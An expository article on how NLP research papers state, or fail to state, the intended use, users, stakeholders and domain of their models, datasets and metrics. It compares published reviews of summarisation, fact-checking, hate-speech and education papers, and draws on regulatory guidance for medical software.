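# Specifying intended use, stakeholders and domain in NLP research papers

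## What a statement of intended use contains

A statement of intended use is the passage in a paper where the authors explain who should use their artefact, for what purpose and on what kind of text. An *artefact* is something that comes with a paper and that other people can use. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds software to handle human language, for instance to translate or summarise it, an artefact may be a system (a trained model, or a method for building one), a dataset of texts that people have labelled by hand, or a metric, meaning a program that scores a system's output. Many papers have no statement of intended use, or only part of one.

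Authors seldom meet the people who use their artefacts. They post them on sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download a model, train it further on their own data and post the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on that site, traced large family trees of models adapted this way. Further down these trees, model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model, get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from an original. Someone who downloads such a model may have little guidance except what the original authors wrote.

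### The parts of a use context

The *use context* is the setting for which authors build an artefact. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research*, reviewed 333 papers on automatic summarisation and urged authors to spell out the people involved, the kind of text, and the benefits and harms those people can expect. An invented paper shows why each part matters. It presents a system that drafts summaries of doctor–patient consultations, and it opens like this:

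> Clinical documentation places a heavy burden on health services, and we address it with a model that automatically summarises doctor–patient consultations.

The sentence gives a problem and a technique but does not say what the summary is for. The summary might go to the doctor to correct and file, to the patient as a letter to take home, to an insurer, or straight into the medical record unread. The *intended use* is the authors' choice among such possibilities, and it specifies what the artefact should do, for whom and for what purpose. An *out-of-scope use* is one they did not build or test it for, and a careful paper names the likely ones.

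*Stakeholders* are all the people whom the system touches. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) separate three roles that authors tend to treat as one. The *intended user*, whom they call the "data actor", acts on the output and might be the doctor in the example. The *data subject* is a person whose words or behaviour the system processes, here the patient and, less obviously, also the doctor. The *model owner* controls whether and how anyone deploys the system, and could be the hospital or a software company. People with none of these roles can also be stakeholders, such as a relative whose illness comes up in the conversation.

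The same study separates *means* from *ends*. Means include both the technique (summarising, classifying, retrieving evidence) and the way someone applies its output. Ends are the goals the means should serve. Schlichtkrull and colleagues combine these elements in one example sentence: journalists should use a classification model owned by a media company to triage politicians' claims, in order to limit misinformation. Without the journalists or the triage, the sentence still sounds purposeful, which is probably why such gaps are easy to miss.

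*Domain* is the kind of text and the setting it comes from. Liu and colleagues started with one category for domain but had to split it, because the domain authors wrote about often differed from the domain of their data. The *intended domain* is where the authors want the work to apply, and the *actual domain* is the text they trained or tested on. For example, a tool that summarises consultations for family doctors might have been trained only on consultations with actors playing patients.

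The statement also needs to name the benefits and harms and say who experiences each. The tool saves the doctor time only if checking the draft takes less time than writing the note. An omitted allergy harms the patient, who may never see the summary. Liu and colleagues quote one team that had considered this for a similar tool and wrote that its natural role was to assist a human scribe (a person who writes up a doctor's notes), not to replace one.

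### A named user and a missing one

*Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) compares two papers, one on fact-checking and one on hate speech, that show how much difference naming a user makes. Both papers have a worthy goal and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

| | Fact-checking paper | Hate-speech paper |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Classify sentences | Classify posts; collect data |
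| How someone applies the output | Identify claims | Identify toxic content |
| Intended user | Professional fact-checkers | Not specified |
| Goal | Fight misinformation | Fight hate |

The fact-checking paper is by Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automated Factchecking*, some of whom worked at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. They describe the job as four tasks: monitoring the media, spotting claims, checking them and publishing the result. Their system does the second. (Chamoun and colleagues file its technique under "classify/score veracity", which does not quite fit, since the system finds claims that someone could check and leaves their truth to people.)

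Konstantinovskiy and colleagues settled several design questions by considering who would use their system. An earlier system, ClaimBuster, scored sentences by how important they were to check. They dropped importance from their labels because they regarded it as an editorial judgement that belongs to fact-checkers. They also preferred a yes-or-no label to a ranking because Full Fact wanted to work from live television subtitles, and nobody can know which sentence will top a ranking until the programme ends. They discarded a distinction between explicit and implicit claims because it made no difference to the fact-checkers' next step. The charity put the system into production, and its users responded well.

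*Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues, 2019) begins with the observation that "current filters are insufficient to prevent the spread of hate speech". The team had paid annotators label about 13,000 tweets in English, French and Arabic for five things: how direct the hostility is, its type, the attribute it attacks, the group it attacks, and how the annotator felt on reading it. The opening does not specify who would act on a classifier's output. A platform might delete posts automatically, a moderator might use the labels to decide which posts to review first, and a sociologist might use them without removing any posts.

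The choice matters for these data because agreement among the annotators was low, between 0.15 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That disagreement is part of the finding for someone studying how differently people react to hostile language, but it gives a platform a reason not to use the data to delete posts without human review.

The 2019 paper's introduction does end by offering the dataset and code to other researchers to extend work on hate-speech detection, which identifies both a use and a user of the dataset. But the paper leaves open how the research would lead to the better filters it mentions at the start. Ousidhoum, first author of the 2019 paper, is also second author of the 2025 critique, so the example is partly self-criticism.

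Other researchers took up the offer. *Highly Generalizable Models for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2022) builds its models from the same tweets and other groups' collections. The account nedjmaou offers the tweets to anyone on Hugging Face as *MLMA_hate_speech*, under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse, including commercial use.

### Papers that seek only knowledge

Not every paper needs an intended user. Some researchers only want to understand something, such as how sarcasm works in abusive posts or where a language model's reasoning breaks down. Chamoun and colleagues count such a paper as clear if the researchers state that knowledge is their aim. They reserve the term *vague framing* for papers whose authors claim a practical goal but leave out who acts on the output or how it serves that goal. For example, an analysis of insults on a forum is clear as linguistics,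 but becomes vague if its authors add that it will help "fight hate" without explaining how.

The test therefore checks whether authors' explanations match their promises, and it does not rank applied work above theory. Chamoun and colleagues apply it to their own work in a single paragraph of about eighty words. They release datasets and a tool that labels how papers frame their purpose. Researchers are the users, the owners and the data subjects. The tool is meant to support large-scale analyses and give authors feedback, and the ends are knowledge about NLP and more transparent writing.

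Authors may state that they did the work purely out of curiosity, but this does not bind the people who download their files. Someone could train a commercial filter on a dataset collected for linguistics, for example. Authors who release something usable therefore still have reason to write down which uses they consider out of scope.

### Reasons for stating it

The most immediate reason to state an intended use is that nobody can choose a sensible test without one in mind. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (2022) points out that the same translation error may be funny in one context and rude in another. Summarisation researchers commonly score systems with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Two summaries of a medical consultation can share nearly every word even if one records a penicillin allergy and the other records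 none. If a paper stated that doctors would rely on the summaries when prescribing, this weakness of ROUGE would be obvious.

A stated use also lets authors foresee harm. Suppose a fact-checking system flags a post as false. The platform might remove it, attach a warning or pass it to a journalist, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that these have different consequences. Removal can push the same message onto other platforms or draw more attention to it. Authors who state only that their system will "identify misinformation" have no particular consequence to examine. Safeguards can also have drawbacks that appear only in context. Liu and colleagues observe that papers calling for human oversight do not address whether it adds to the work the system was supposed to save. For example, a doctor who must compare every draft with a recording may have more work than one who types the note.

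Naming the intended users also invites criticism from outside the team. Several fact-checking papers propose giving professional fact-checkers a score for how likely a claim is to be true, but according to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, fact-checkers have expressed strong scepticism that such scores are useful. A team that names fact-checkers as its users can ask them, and will probably hear this before building anything. If the stated aim is only to "combat fake news", the team may keep improving a score nobody wants, because no particular group has been given a reason to object.

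The last reason is misuse. Chamoun and colleagues warn that a reader may mistake a classifier that outputs only a label for an automated decision tool, although a decision would also need context and an explanation. The 2019 hate-speech paper contains an example, a tweet whose writer uses slurs while describing a personal experience. A platform that deletes tweets based only on the label could silence that writer.

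This is the weakest of the four reasons, at least as a promise of less misuse. Schlichtkrull and colleagues concede that people often use artefacts in ways their designers never foresaw, and a warning can get lost as people pass a model on. Neither they nor Chamoun and colleagues measured whether clearer statements reduce misuse. Still, a written limit gives later critics something to cite.

### Earlier work on purpose and context

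In the position paper *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) distinguished three groups of factors that shape a summary: *input factors* (what the source text is like), *purpose factors* (what the summary is for) and *output factors* (what form it takes). She considered purpose the most important and wrote that "it is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for." She thought no summary could be good for every purpose, and complained that researchers often left the purpose unstated, perhaps because they thought it obvious.

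She divided purpose into situation, audience and use. The situation is "tied" when the designer knows in advance who will use the summary, for what and when, and "floating" otherwise. The audience may be narrow or mixed. Uses include deciding whether to fetch the source, previewing it, replacing it and refreshing one's memory of it. These distinctions apply fairly well to the consultation summariser. A doctor refreshing her memory before a follow-up visit may need only a few lines, while a colleague who has never met the patient needs a summary that can replace the whole conversation.

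Her example was a service that summarises book reviews for public librarians deciding what to buy. The situation is floating, the audience is mixed, and the summary replaces a review the librarian may not have at hand. From this she derived what the summary should look like and a demanding test of whether librarians buy the same books after reading the summaries as they would after reading the full reviews.

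Evaluation specialists in Europe were reaching similar conclusions about language technology in general. In 1993 the European Commission launched EAGLES (Expert Advisory Groups in Language Engineering Standards), which included a working group on evaluation. King and Maegaard (1998), in *Issues in Natural Language Systems Evaluation*, contrast its approach with the American government's research competitions of the time, which compared systems "divorced from any context of use". EAGLES instead drew up user profiles that weighted each feature of a product according to the user's task. For example, a native speaker using a spelling checker may need only to see that a word is wrong, while someone writing in a foreign language needs the right word among the suggestions, possibly at the top of the list. King and Maegaard conclude that quality can be measured only for a particular user and task.

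That conclusion depends on what counts as part of the system. King's *Evaluation Design* illustrates this with an aircraft. For the pilots, the system is the airframe and the flight controls. For the passengers, it also includes the crew, so an evaluation could cover whether the crew will bring a second gin and tonic. Similarly, testing a consultation summarisation model alone is different from testing it together with a doctor who edits its drafts.

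A successor project, ISLE (International Standards for Language Engineering), turned these ideas into FEMTI, a working catalogue for machine translation. *FEMTI* (King, Popescu-Belis and Hovy, 2003) links a structured list of tasks, users and input texts to a list of system qualities and ways to measure them. King and colleagues noted that a quality that is indispensable in one context can be irrelevant in another. Estrella, Popescu-Belis and King, in *The FEMTI guidelines for contextual MT evaluation*, later described a web version and applied it to two cases. In the first, an organisation that wants to monitor large volumes of foreign text should look at terminology, consistency, speed, ease of installation and cost. In the second, the same organisation translates product manuals for customers and should look at fidelity, readability, punctuation and reliability, with consistency the only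 text quality that applies in both cases.

EAGLES and FEMTI mainly served people choosing or assessing a product for a particular task. Researchers usually have no buyer asking what their work is for, and stating a purpose did not become as common in their papers. More than twenty years after Sparck Jones's paper, ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020), in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, found that purpose factors still received little attention in summarisation research. They surveyed 82 students at Dutch universities about summaries that other people or programs had made for them. Those who remembered a real one selected between two and three uses for it on average, whereas most research systems aimed at only one, a general overview of the text.

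## How often papers state use, users and domain

Since 2023, researchers have published four reviews that count how often NLP authors explain who their work is for. The reviews cover summarisation, fact-checking, hate-speech detection and educational technology. Summarisation researchers seldom mention users. Those working on fact-checking and hate speech often promise to fight a social problem without explaining who would act on the output. Educational technology researchers usually mention learners but rarely involve them.

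All four reviews rely on *coding*, in which people read each paper and assign labels from a list, such as "mentions users". Coders can disagree, so three of the reviews report how closely theirs agreed. They usually use Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

### Users in summarisation papers

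Liu and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, for papers from 2020 to 2022 with "summarization" in the title or abstract. They excluded workshop papers, demonstrations and papers on other topics, which left 333. The team coded 60 of these in pairs while still working out the categories. Team members then coded another 131 alone, with one person doing 84 of them. Seven paid graduate students coded the last 142 in video sessions, with a member of the team present to answer questions. Coding a paper took about 23 minutes on average.

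The team reports no agreement score. They argue that discussing ambiguous cases was more useful than measuring agreement for finding problems and roughly estimating how common they are. That is reasonable for discovering kinds of problems, but 273 of the 333 papers each had only one coder, so nobody can tell how much the percentages would change with a different coder.

About 76% of the papers mention some stakeholder, but these are mostly human annotators, whom authors bring up when they describe how they tested a system. Fewer than half of the papers mention anyone else. Only 74 papers (22%) mention existing or expected users, and about 12% mention other researchers.

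In 18 of the 74 papers, most of them on general-purpose summarisation, the authors write about what "a user" might want without indicating who that is. The other 56, about 17% of the whole sample, describe the users and how they would benefit. In 40 of the 74 papers the authors hope to save somebody work, and in about a fifth they hope to please customers, for example by summarising product reviews for shoppers.

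The invented consultation paper from the previous section would probably count as mentioning a stakeholder because its opening sentence refers to health services, but it would not count as mentioning a user.

Liu and colleagues also recorded the intended domain. They labelled 173 papers (52%) "general", but the label covers two different cases: authors who claim that their work suits any text, and authors who name no domain in the introduction. The figure therefore cannot show how many authors simply left the domain out. (Many of the "general" systems had only ever processed news.)

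Only 45 papers (14%) have an ethics section, which would be a natural place to discuss use. In 21 of these (6% of all papers), the authors describe the intended use or its broader context. In three, they mention that a person should oversee the system, and in two of those they specify who. When authors discuss people in the ethics sections, they cover annotators' pay (13 papers), privacy (13) and benefits to users (15), but often overlook possible harm to the same people. When the authors submitted their work, some conferences did not yet require a section on limitations or ethics.

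### Vague framings in fact-checking papers

Authors can mention users without explaining what those users would do with the output. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore coded means, ends and stakeholders together in the 100 most cited papers from a public list on automated fact-checking and related tasks, such as detecting rumours. The papers date from 2008 to 2021, and 77 appeared in 2018 or later.

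Two authors extracted passages from the introductions, and from the abstracts if something was missing. They coded only what the passages state outright. After one pass, they unified their labels, drew a flowchart for difficult decisions and recoded all the papers. Their agreement on the framings, which they call "narratives", was 0.76 (alpha).

They found vague framings in 56 of the 100 papers and distinguished three types.

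*Vague identification* (31 papers) means that the authors propose detecting misinformation to limit it, but do not explain what happens to an item after detection. For example, Wang and colleagues (2018) describe the damage fake news can do and conclude that the world needs an automatic detector.

In *vague opposition* (19 papers), the authors name a technique and a goal but no application of the output. For example, Thorne and colleagues (2018) introduced FEVER, a widely used dataset of purpose-written claims based on Wikipedia. In the passage that Schlichtkrull and colleagues quote, Thorne and colleagues observe that the amount of text online has increased the demand for verification, and then present the dataset.

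*Vague debunking* (14 papers) comes closer to a real activity. These papers aim to help produce evidence-backed refutations, as professional fact-checkers do, but do not say whether the system should assist fact-checkers or replace them. Derczynski and colleagues (2017), for instance, stress the value of gathering opinions and evidence from many sources while news is breaking, but do not identify who would gather them.

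The three counts add up to 64 because some papers contain more than one type.

The same distinctions work outside fact-checking. The consultation paper's opening gives a technique (summarising) and a goal (relieving a burden) but doesn't explain how one leads to the other, so it resembles vague opposition. If the opening also said that the system writes the clinical note, but not whether a doctor checks it, the problem would resemble vague debunking.

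Schlichtkrull and colleagues also counted how often authors name an intended user. Authors did so in 51% of the clear framings, 7.1% of vague identification, 6.7% of vague opposition and none of vague debunking. This contrast comes partly from the definitions, since a missing user is one of the marks of vague debunking and a zero there is expected.

The 51% is more informative because it shows that about half of even the clear framings lack a named user. Some may not need one, since a researcher who studies fact-checking only to learn about language has no user in mind, and in a fully automated system no journalist acts on the output.

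When authors name a user, they name a professional journalist in 62% of cases. The people whose claims the system checks are mostly ordinary social media users, but authors rarely describe them as its users. No paper in the sample names human content moderators as users, although moderators are among the people most likely to handle a flagged post. Authors say who would own the system in 10.2% of clear framings and 2.8% of vague ones.

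The review's rates for individual elements, such as 18.5% for professional journalists as users, are not comparable with the counts of papers above. In the main text, Schlichtkrull and colleagues call these rates shares of narratives, but in the appendix they call them shares of papers. Several are as low as 0.4%, which is impossible as a share of 100 papers.

### Recounting the hate-speech papers

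Chamoun and colleagues applied almost the same scheme to 49 highly cited papers on hate speech from leading venues in NLP and computational social science. They give no years when describing the sample. Two researchers coded the abstracts and introductions, again in two rounds, and reached an alpha of 0.61. This is below the usual minimum, so the results for individual types are less reliable than those for fact-checking.

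The new field needed two new vague types. In *vague moderation*, the authors want to help moderate a platform but do not explain how, or whether a person remains involved. In *vague data analysis*, they study hateful language and claim this will help fight hate, without explaining how.

Chamoun and colleagues report that vague identification makes up 44.7% of the labels in their dataset, and all the vague types together 64.5%. A paper can have several framings, so the 49 papers received 76 labels between them. Vague identification is considerably more common when counted by paper, since coders found it 34 times, and 34 of 49 papers is 69%.

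The share of papers with at least one vague framing of any type is harder to work out. There are 49 vague labels, which matches the number of papers only by coincidence. The 15 labels for vague moderation and vague data analysis might all belong to papers that also have vague identification, or none of them might, so the share is between 69% and 100%.

Chamoun and colleagues write that around 15% of papers specify a practical application, such as helping moderators or making language models less toxic, but this figure is a share of labels (11 of 76). Those labels could cover up to 11 papers, or 22%. Another 16 papers (33%) include a scientific curiosity framing, which also counts as clear.

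### Coding papers by machine

Reading papers by hand is slow, so Chamoun and colleagues built a tool to do it. The tool first prompts a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with questions about each paragraph, such as who the authors expect to act on the output. The model generates ten answers to each question, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "absent" and "not mentioned". The tool then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group.

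The next step combines these scores by means of logical rules. The team derived the rules from hand-coded papers and then refined them by hand. For vague identification in fact-checking, the rule is:

> intended user = not specified AND application = identify claims

The tool uses the lower of the two scores for an "and" and the higher for an "or". For example, if it gives 0.9 to "identify claims" and 0.6 to "not specified", a rule joining them with "and" scores 0.6. To score a whole paper, the tool takes each element's highest score in any paragraph. For "not specified" it takes the lowest, so a single paragraph naming journalists can be enough to show that the paper specifies a user.

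Finally, the tool turns the results into short explanations with high, medium or low confidence. Gemini uses these explanations, along with text from the paper, definitions and examples, to choose the final labels.

Those labels often differ from the ones people chose. Chamoun and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of labels that the tool and the human coders shared by the number that either assigned. If the coders chose two labels and the tool chose one of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is one third. The average overlap was 35% on fact-checking papers set aside for testing and 31% on the hate-speech papers. For Gemini without the rules, the averages were 28% and 17%.

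Most of the tool's errors seem to come from coding the paragraphs. The team also ran the rules on elements people had coded and scored how high the right framings ranked, with 1 meaning always at the top. The score was about 0.85 with the human coding and 0.52 with the tool's own.

The tool is better at detecting whether a framing is vague at all. When it labels a framing vague, it is right 76% of the time for fact-checking and 86% for hate speech. But its F1 scores, which combine precision and completeness, are only 59% and 70%. This implies that it finds about half of the vague framings in fact-checking and three fifths of those in hate speech.

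Chamoun and colleagues then ran the tool on 102 fact-checking papers from January 2023 to December 2024 and compared the output with the older hand-coded sample. Proposals for fully automated fact-checking fell from 22% of papers to 7.8%, while proposals to assist journalists rose from 18% to 27.5%. Among the separate elements, replacing human fact-checkers fell from 24% to 3.9%, identifying misleading claims for people to review rose from 36% to 55.9%, and generating justifications rose from 9% to 21.6%. Vague debunking and scientific curiosity also became more common, and vague opposition became less common. Scientific curiosity rose because many researchers now test what large language models can do.

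Some of these findings are more reliable than others, because the tool's accuracy varies widely between types. Its F1 score on the test papers is 57% for assisting journalists, 51% for full automation, 32% for vague debunking, 20% for scientific curiosity and 4% for vague opposition.

The shift from replacing fact-checkers to helping them is the most believable result, because it is large and the tool detects these two framings better than most of the others. The rise in vague debunking is much less certain. Chamoun and colleagues acknowledge that the tool sometimes defaults to this label because it is so broad, and they cite one of Chamoun's own earlier papers as an example of this error. The tool hardly ever detects vague opposition, so it would probably have reported a fall even if nothing had changed.

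The team argues that small errors cancel out when the tool processes many papers. This is true if the errors fall equally in all directions, but they add up if the tool chooses one label too often.

### Mentioning people and involving them

*Incentives Of EdTech* (Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on tools for teaching and assessment, such as essay scoring, grammar correction and automated tutors. Of these, 160 came from two specialist workshops and 44 from larger conferences. Three of the authors coded the papers, spending about 45 minutes on each. All three coded the same 25 papers to measure agreement and divided up the rest.

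For stakeholders mentioned, alpha was 0.49 overall but 0.79 for teachers. It was −0.03 for learners, even though the coders gave the same answer 92% of the time. Nearly every paper mentions learners, so coders would agree about as often by chance, and alpha corrects for chance agreement. All three coders agreed every time on whether anyone had put a system into real use.

Learners or students appear in 170 of the papers (83%) and teachers in 97 (48%). In 110 papers the authors give helping a stakeholder as a reason for the work, and in 43 they give only a technical reason. In 125 papers (61%) the authors state that learners will benefit, and in 55 (27%) they state that teachers will. The figure for teachers in the abstract is 33.3%, which includes papers where the coders inferred a benefit that the authors had not mentioned.

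Far fewer papers involve stakeholders in the research than mention them. Of the 97 papers that mention teachers, 26 include them in any role, and of the 170 that mention learners, 38 do. When they are included, teachers mostly label or rate data without a say in the design, and learners are mostly test subjects. Domain experts are included more often, in 57% of the papers that mention them, partly because researchers recruit them as annotators. Parents appear in two of the 204 papers.

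Gaudeau and colleagues describe a pattern in which researchers mention teachers in the motivation, usually as overworked or expensive, but don't consult them, include them in the evaluation or list them among those who benefit. The consultation paper could easily treat doctors the same way, by citing their workload in its first sentence and never examining whether a draft summary would reduce it.

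Even fewer papers, 20 of the 204 (9.8%), report giving a system to real users outside the laboratory, while 162 present a system that had not reached real users. Gaudeau and colleagues later call the 9.8% a share of "system papers", but it is a share of all 204. Excluding the surveys and datasets would raise it to 11% at most.

They do not consider this a failing in itself, since basic research may come long before any use. They object that authors rarely discuss how the system might come to be used, including what kind of classroom it would suit and who would need to take part. Authors can provide this information without deploying the system.

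*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) found a similar drop in a narrower area, NLP analysis of students' evaluations of their teachers. Of 421 studies from 2015 to 2026, 258 (61%) at least demonstrated an output that somebody might use, but only 49 (12%) had an intended user evaluate it. The 49 would not include a study that described its intended users in full but did not test the output with them.

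### Comparing the reviews

The percentages in these reviews have different bases, which the last column of the table gives.

| Review | What the coders counted | Result | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mentions any stakeholder | 76% | 333 summarisation papers, 2020–2022 |
| | Mentions users | 22% (74) | the same 333 papers |
| | Describes who the users are | 17% (56) | the same 333 papers |
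| | Has an ethics section | 14% (45) | the same 333 papers |
| | Discusses intended use there | 47% (21) | the 45 papers with an ethics section |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | Has a vague framing | 56% (56) | 100 highly cited fact-checking papers, 2008–2021 |
| | Has vague identification | 31% (31) | the same 100 papers |
| | Names an intended user | 51% | clear framings |
| | Names an intended user | 0–7% | vague framings, depending on type |
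| Chamoun and colleagues, by hand | Has vague identification | 69% (34) | 49 highly cited hate-speech papers, years not given |
| | Label is a vague type | 64% (49) | 76 framing labels on those papers |
| Chamoun and colleagues, by machine | Proposes full automation | 8% (8) | 102 fact-checking papers, 2023–2024 |
| Gaudeau and colleagues | Mentions learners | 83% (170) | 204 education papers, 2024–2025 |
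| | Mentions teachers | 48% (97) | the same 204 papers |
| | Involves teachers | 27% (26) | the 97 papers that mention teachers |
| | Reports real use | 10% (20) | the same 204 papers |

Liu and colleagues found that 22% of summarisation papers mention users, and Gaudeau and colleagues found that 83% of education papers mention learners. The difference does not show that education researchers explain intended use better, because the two studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted people who use a system, while Gaudeau and colleagues counted any mention of learners, who in a paper on essay scoring may only be the people whose essays the system marks. The people involved in education are also obvious, whereas anyone could read a summary.

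The two hand counts of framings are the best pair to compare because the coders used nearly the same scheme on the same parts of the papers, and both samples consist of highly cited work. Vague identification appears in 31% of the fact-checking papers and 69% of the hate-speech papers, a gap too wide for sample size to explain. Vague types also make up a smaller share of all framing labels in the fact-checking review (about 47%) than in the hate-speech review (64%). Highly cited hate-speech papers therefore seem vaguer, though the lower agreement between the coders leaves the size of the difference uncertain.

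The three people who wrote the fact-checking review also worked on the hate-speech review. This helps with consistency, but both counts depend on the same few people's idea of what is vague. A recount by another team would be useful.

Both counts also depend on how authors present their work in the introduction, so a paper that names its users only in a later discussion section would appear vague. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose introductions because earlier work had found that authors mostly describe intended uses there. The choice of highly cited papers also limits the results, because the work that other researchers imitate may not be typical.

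### Whether papers have become clearer

Nobody has yet established whether authors state intended uses more or less clearly than they used to. The reviews cover different fields in different years, so comparing them by date would mostly show differences between summarisation and education, not change over time.

Only fact-checking has counts from two periods. People coded the older sample, the 100 most cited papers, while a machine coded the newer sample of recent papers. Either difference could change the percentages even if researchers write the same way as before.

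Schlichtkrull and colleagues sorted the 100 papers in the older sample by year and found that fewer authors over time expected people to act directly on a true-or-false label. More proposed to identify claims for people to check or to provide evidence, but more also proposed to replace human fact-checkers. If the later fall in proposals for full automation is real, it reversed an earlier rise. Chamoun and colleagues think the fall happened because researchers became more aware of what large language models do badly, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

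A fairer comparison would use the tool on the older papers too, so that both counts come from a machine. It would still be flawed, because the team used some of those papers to develop the tool. Hand-coding a random sample from each year would be better.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) tracks how fully authors described their human annotators from 2018 to 2025 and compares the years before and after the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022. There seems to be no equivalent series for intended uses and users. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines a separate kind of evidence, authors' answers on the checklist itself, for one large conference.

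### Newer counts and missing fields

In *Beyond Good Intentions* (August 2026), Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla used a version of the fact-checking scheme to code 100 papers on multilingual research and on languages with little digital text. In 55% of the papers, the authors aim to serve a particular community, and in 48% they aim to reduce inequality more broadly. Two of the three researchers did the coding and agreed over 90% of the time, without correcting for chance agreement.

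They define a type called *vague serving*, in which authors present a technical contribution as good for a community without evidence or a clear account of how it would help. They made up their examples to avoid embarrassing anyone, including an introduction that offers a new benchmark as a step toward "linguistic justice" for speakers of English. They found that 42% of the real papers relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, unproven threats, self-citation and broad promises with little connection to the technical work.

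The way Ousidhoum and colleagues chose papers probably raises these rates. They began with well-known studies and then added others, partly by searching for terms such as "revival" and "decolonization". Authors who use those words are more likely than most to promise social change. The review is good evidence that such promises often lack support, but weaker evidence of how common they are across the field.

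The available count for mental health papers is about testing. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) coded 135 papers published in the ACL Anthology over the five years to November 2025. Half relied only on automatic scores, and just over half involved no human evaluation. The researchers did not count how many authors named the intended patient or therapist.

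One count that does cover users comes from human-computer interaction research, outside NLP. In *Self-Care and Mental Health* (2026), 47.3% of papers on self-care tools either describe their users as the general population or set no limit on who the users are. This figure combines deliberate choices with omissions, as does the "general" domain label in summarisation.

Large parts of NLP appear to have no such count, including machine translation, question answering, speech recognition and general-purpose chat assistants. Clinical NLP also lacks one. The summarisation review includes only 17 papers with a medical domain and does not report separately how many of them mention users, so there is no figure for how often papers on systems like the consultation summariser state whether the summary is for the doctor or the patient.

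## Writing down the intended use

Authors can write a statement of intended use by answering six questions. The questions below start with the technique, which every paper already describes, and end with the goal. The example answers are for the invented consultation paper.

1. What does the system do? It generates a short summary from the transcript of a consultation.
2. What happens to the summary? It becomes the first draft of the note in the patient's record.
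3. Who acts on it? The family doctor who saw the patient edits the draft and saves it.
4. Who controls deployment? The doctor's practice decides whether to use the system.
5. Whose data does the system process? It processes the words of the patient and the doctor, including what they say about other people.
6. What is the goal? Doctors should spend less time writing notes.

The example sentence about journalists by Schlichtkrull and colleagues has a place for each answer. Without the details, the pattern is:

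> [Users] should use [a technique] owned by [an organisation] to [carry out a task] on [text] from [data subjects], in order to [reach a goal].

For the consultation paper, this gives:

> Family doctors should use a summarisation model controlled by their practice to draft notes from conversations with patients, so they spend less time writing.

The goal is now clearer than in the paper's original opening, where a "heavy burden on health services" might mean doctors' time, the cost of typists or a backlog of unsent letters.

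Companies that sell medical software have to answer similar questions. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wants them to describe the product's function, patients, users and operating environment. According to the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the description of the function should cover the inputs, the outputs, what the user does with them and where this fits into a patient's care. The guidance is for manufacturers, but it is also useful to researchers writing papers because it describes common mistakes and how to correct them.

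Chamoun and colleagues' paragraph about their own paper is a good model for length and layout. They put the name of the element in brackets after each answer, so a reader can quickly see if an element is missing. Their limitations section adds an out-of-scope use, saying that nobody should use the tool for peer review or to decide whether to accept a paper, because it is not precise enough to judge the quality of research. Someone who reads only the introduction will miss this warning, so it would be better placed beside the intended use.

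### Replacing a person or assisting one

Authors need to state whether the system replaces a person or helps one, because the same motivation can lead to either. Schlichtkrull and colleagues illustrate this with introductions they invented for their coding guidelines. Two explain that false claims appear faster than journalists can check them. One then concludes that "the process must be automated". In the other, journalists use the system to decide which claims to check first or to find evidence faster. A third introduction describes what fact-checking organisations do and then presents a classifier, so the reader cannot tell whether the classifier is meant to replace fact-checkers or help them.

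For medical software, the choice can affect a product's legal status. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) covers software that turns spoken conversations into text, and one of its examples is almost identical to the consultation summariser. In that example, the software only summarises what people said, and a clinician reviews and edits the summary before it enters the patient's record. The MHRA does not count this as a medical device, but it does count a system that saves transcripts without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs and orders them. The second system differs from the first in several ways, so the examples do not show how the MHRA would treat a summariser that differed only in skipping the review.

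Giving the doctor the final say is not enough if the doctor stops checking. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports a February 2026 discussion about TORTUS, a product that turns consultations into notes and letters. Participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors come to trust an accurate system and stop checking its notes, so their review no longer works as a safeguard. They had not measured this risk, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite research on other AI tools showing that users often accepted wrong suggestions without double-checking. The consultation team could therefore specify what the doctor should compare with the transcript, such as medicines, doses and allergies.

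### One use or several

The same summariser could also write a letter for the patient. Each use needs its own sentence and its own test, because the two have little in common. The patient needs plain language and advice on what to do next, and may not notice a wrong dose.

Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, recommend a single central purpose for each project, together with the limitations that the team is willing to accept. They give three examples from medical text processing:

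- A new algorithm that only has to prove a concept may be slow or make many errors.
- A system that extracts data for a clinical study has to be accurate, but it does not have to be original.
- A commercial system has to cope with large and varied collections of documents, which developers achieve by limiting its scope.

Their method covers only extracting facts from medical records. They exclude summarisation because generating text requires different design and evaluation, though their advice about purpose seems to apply to it equally well. The exclusion is also a good example of an out-of-scope statement because it names a neighbouring task and gives the reason.

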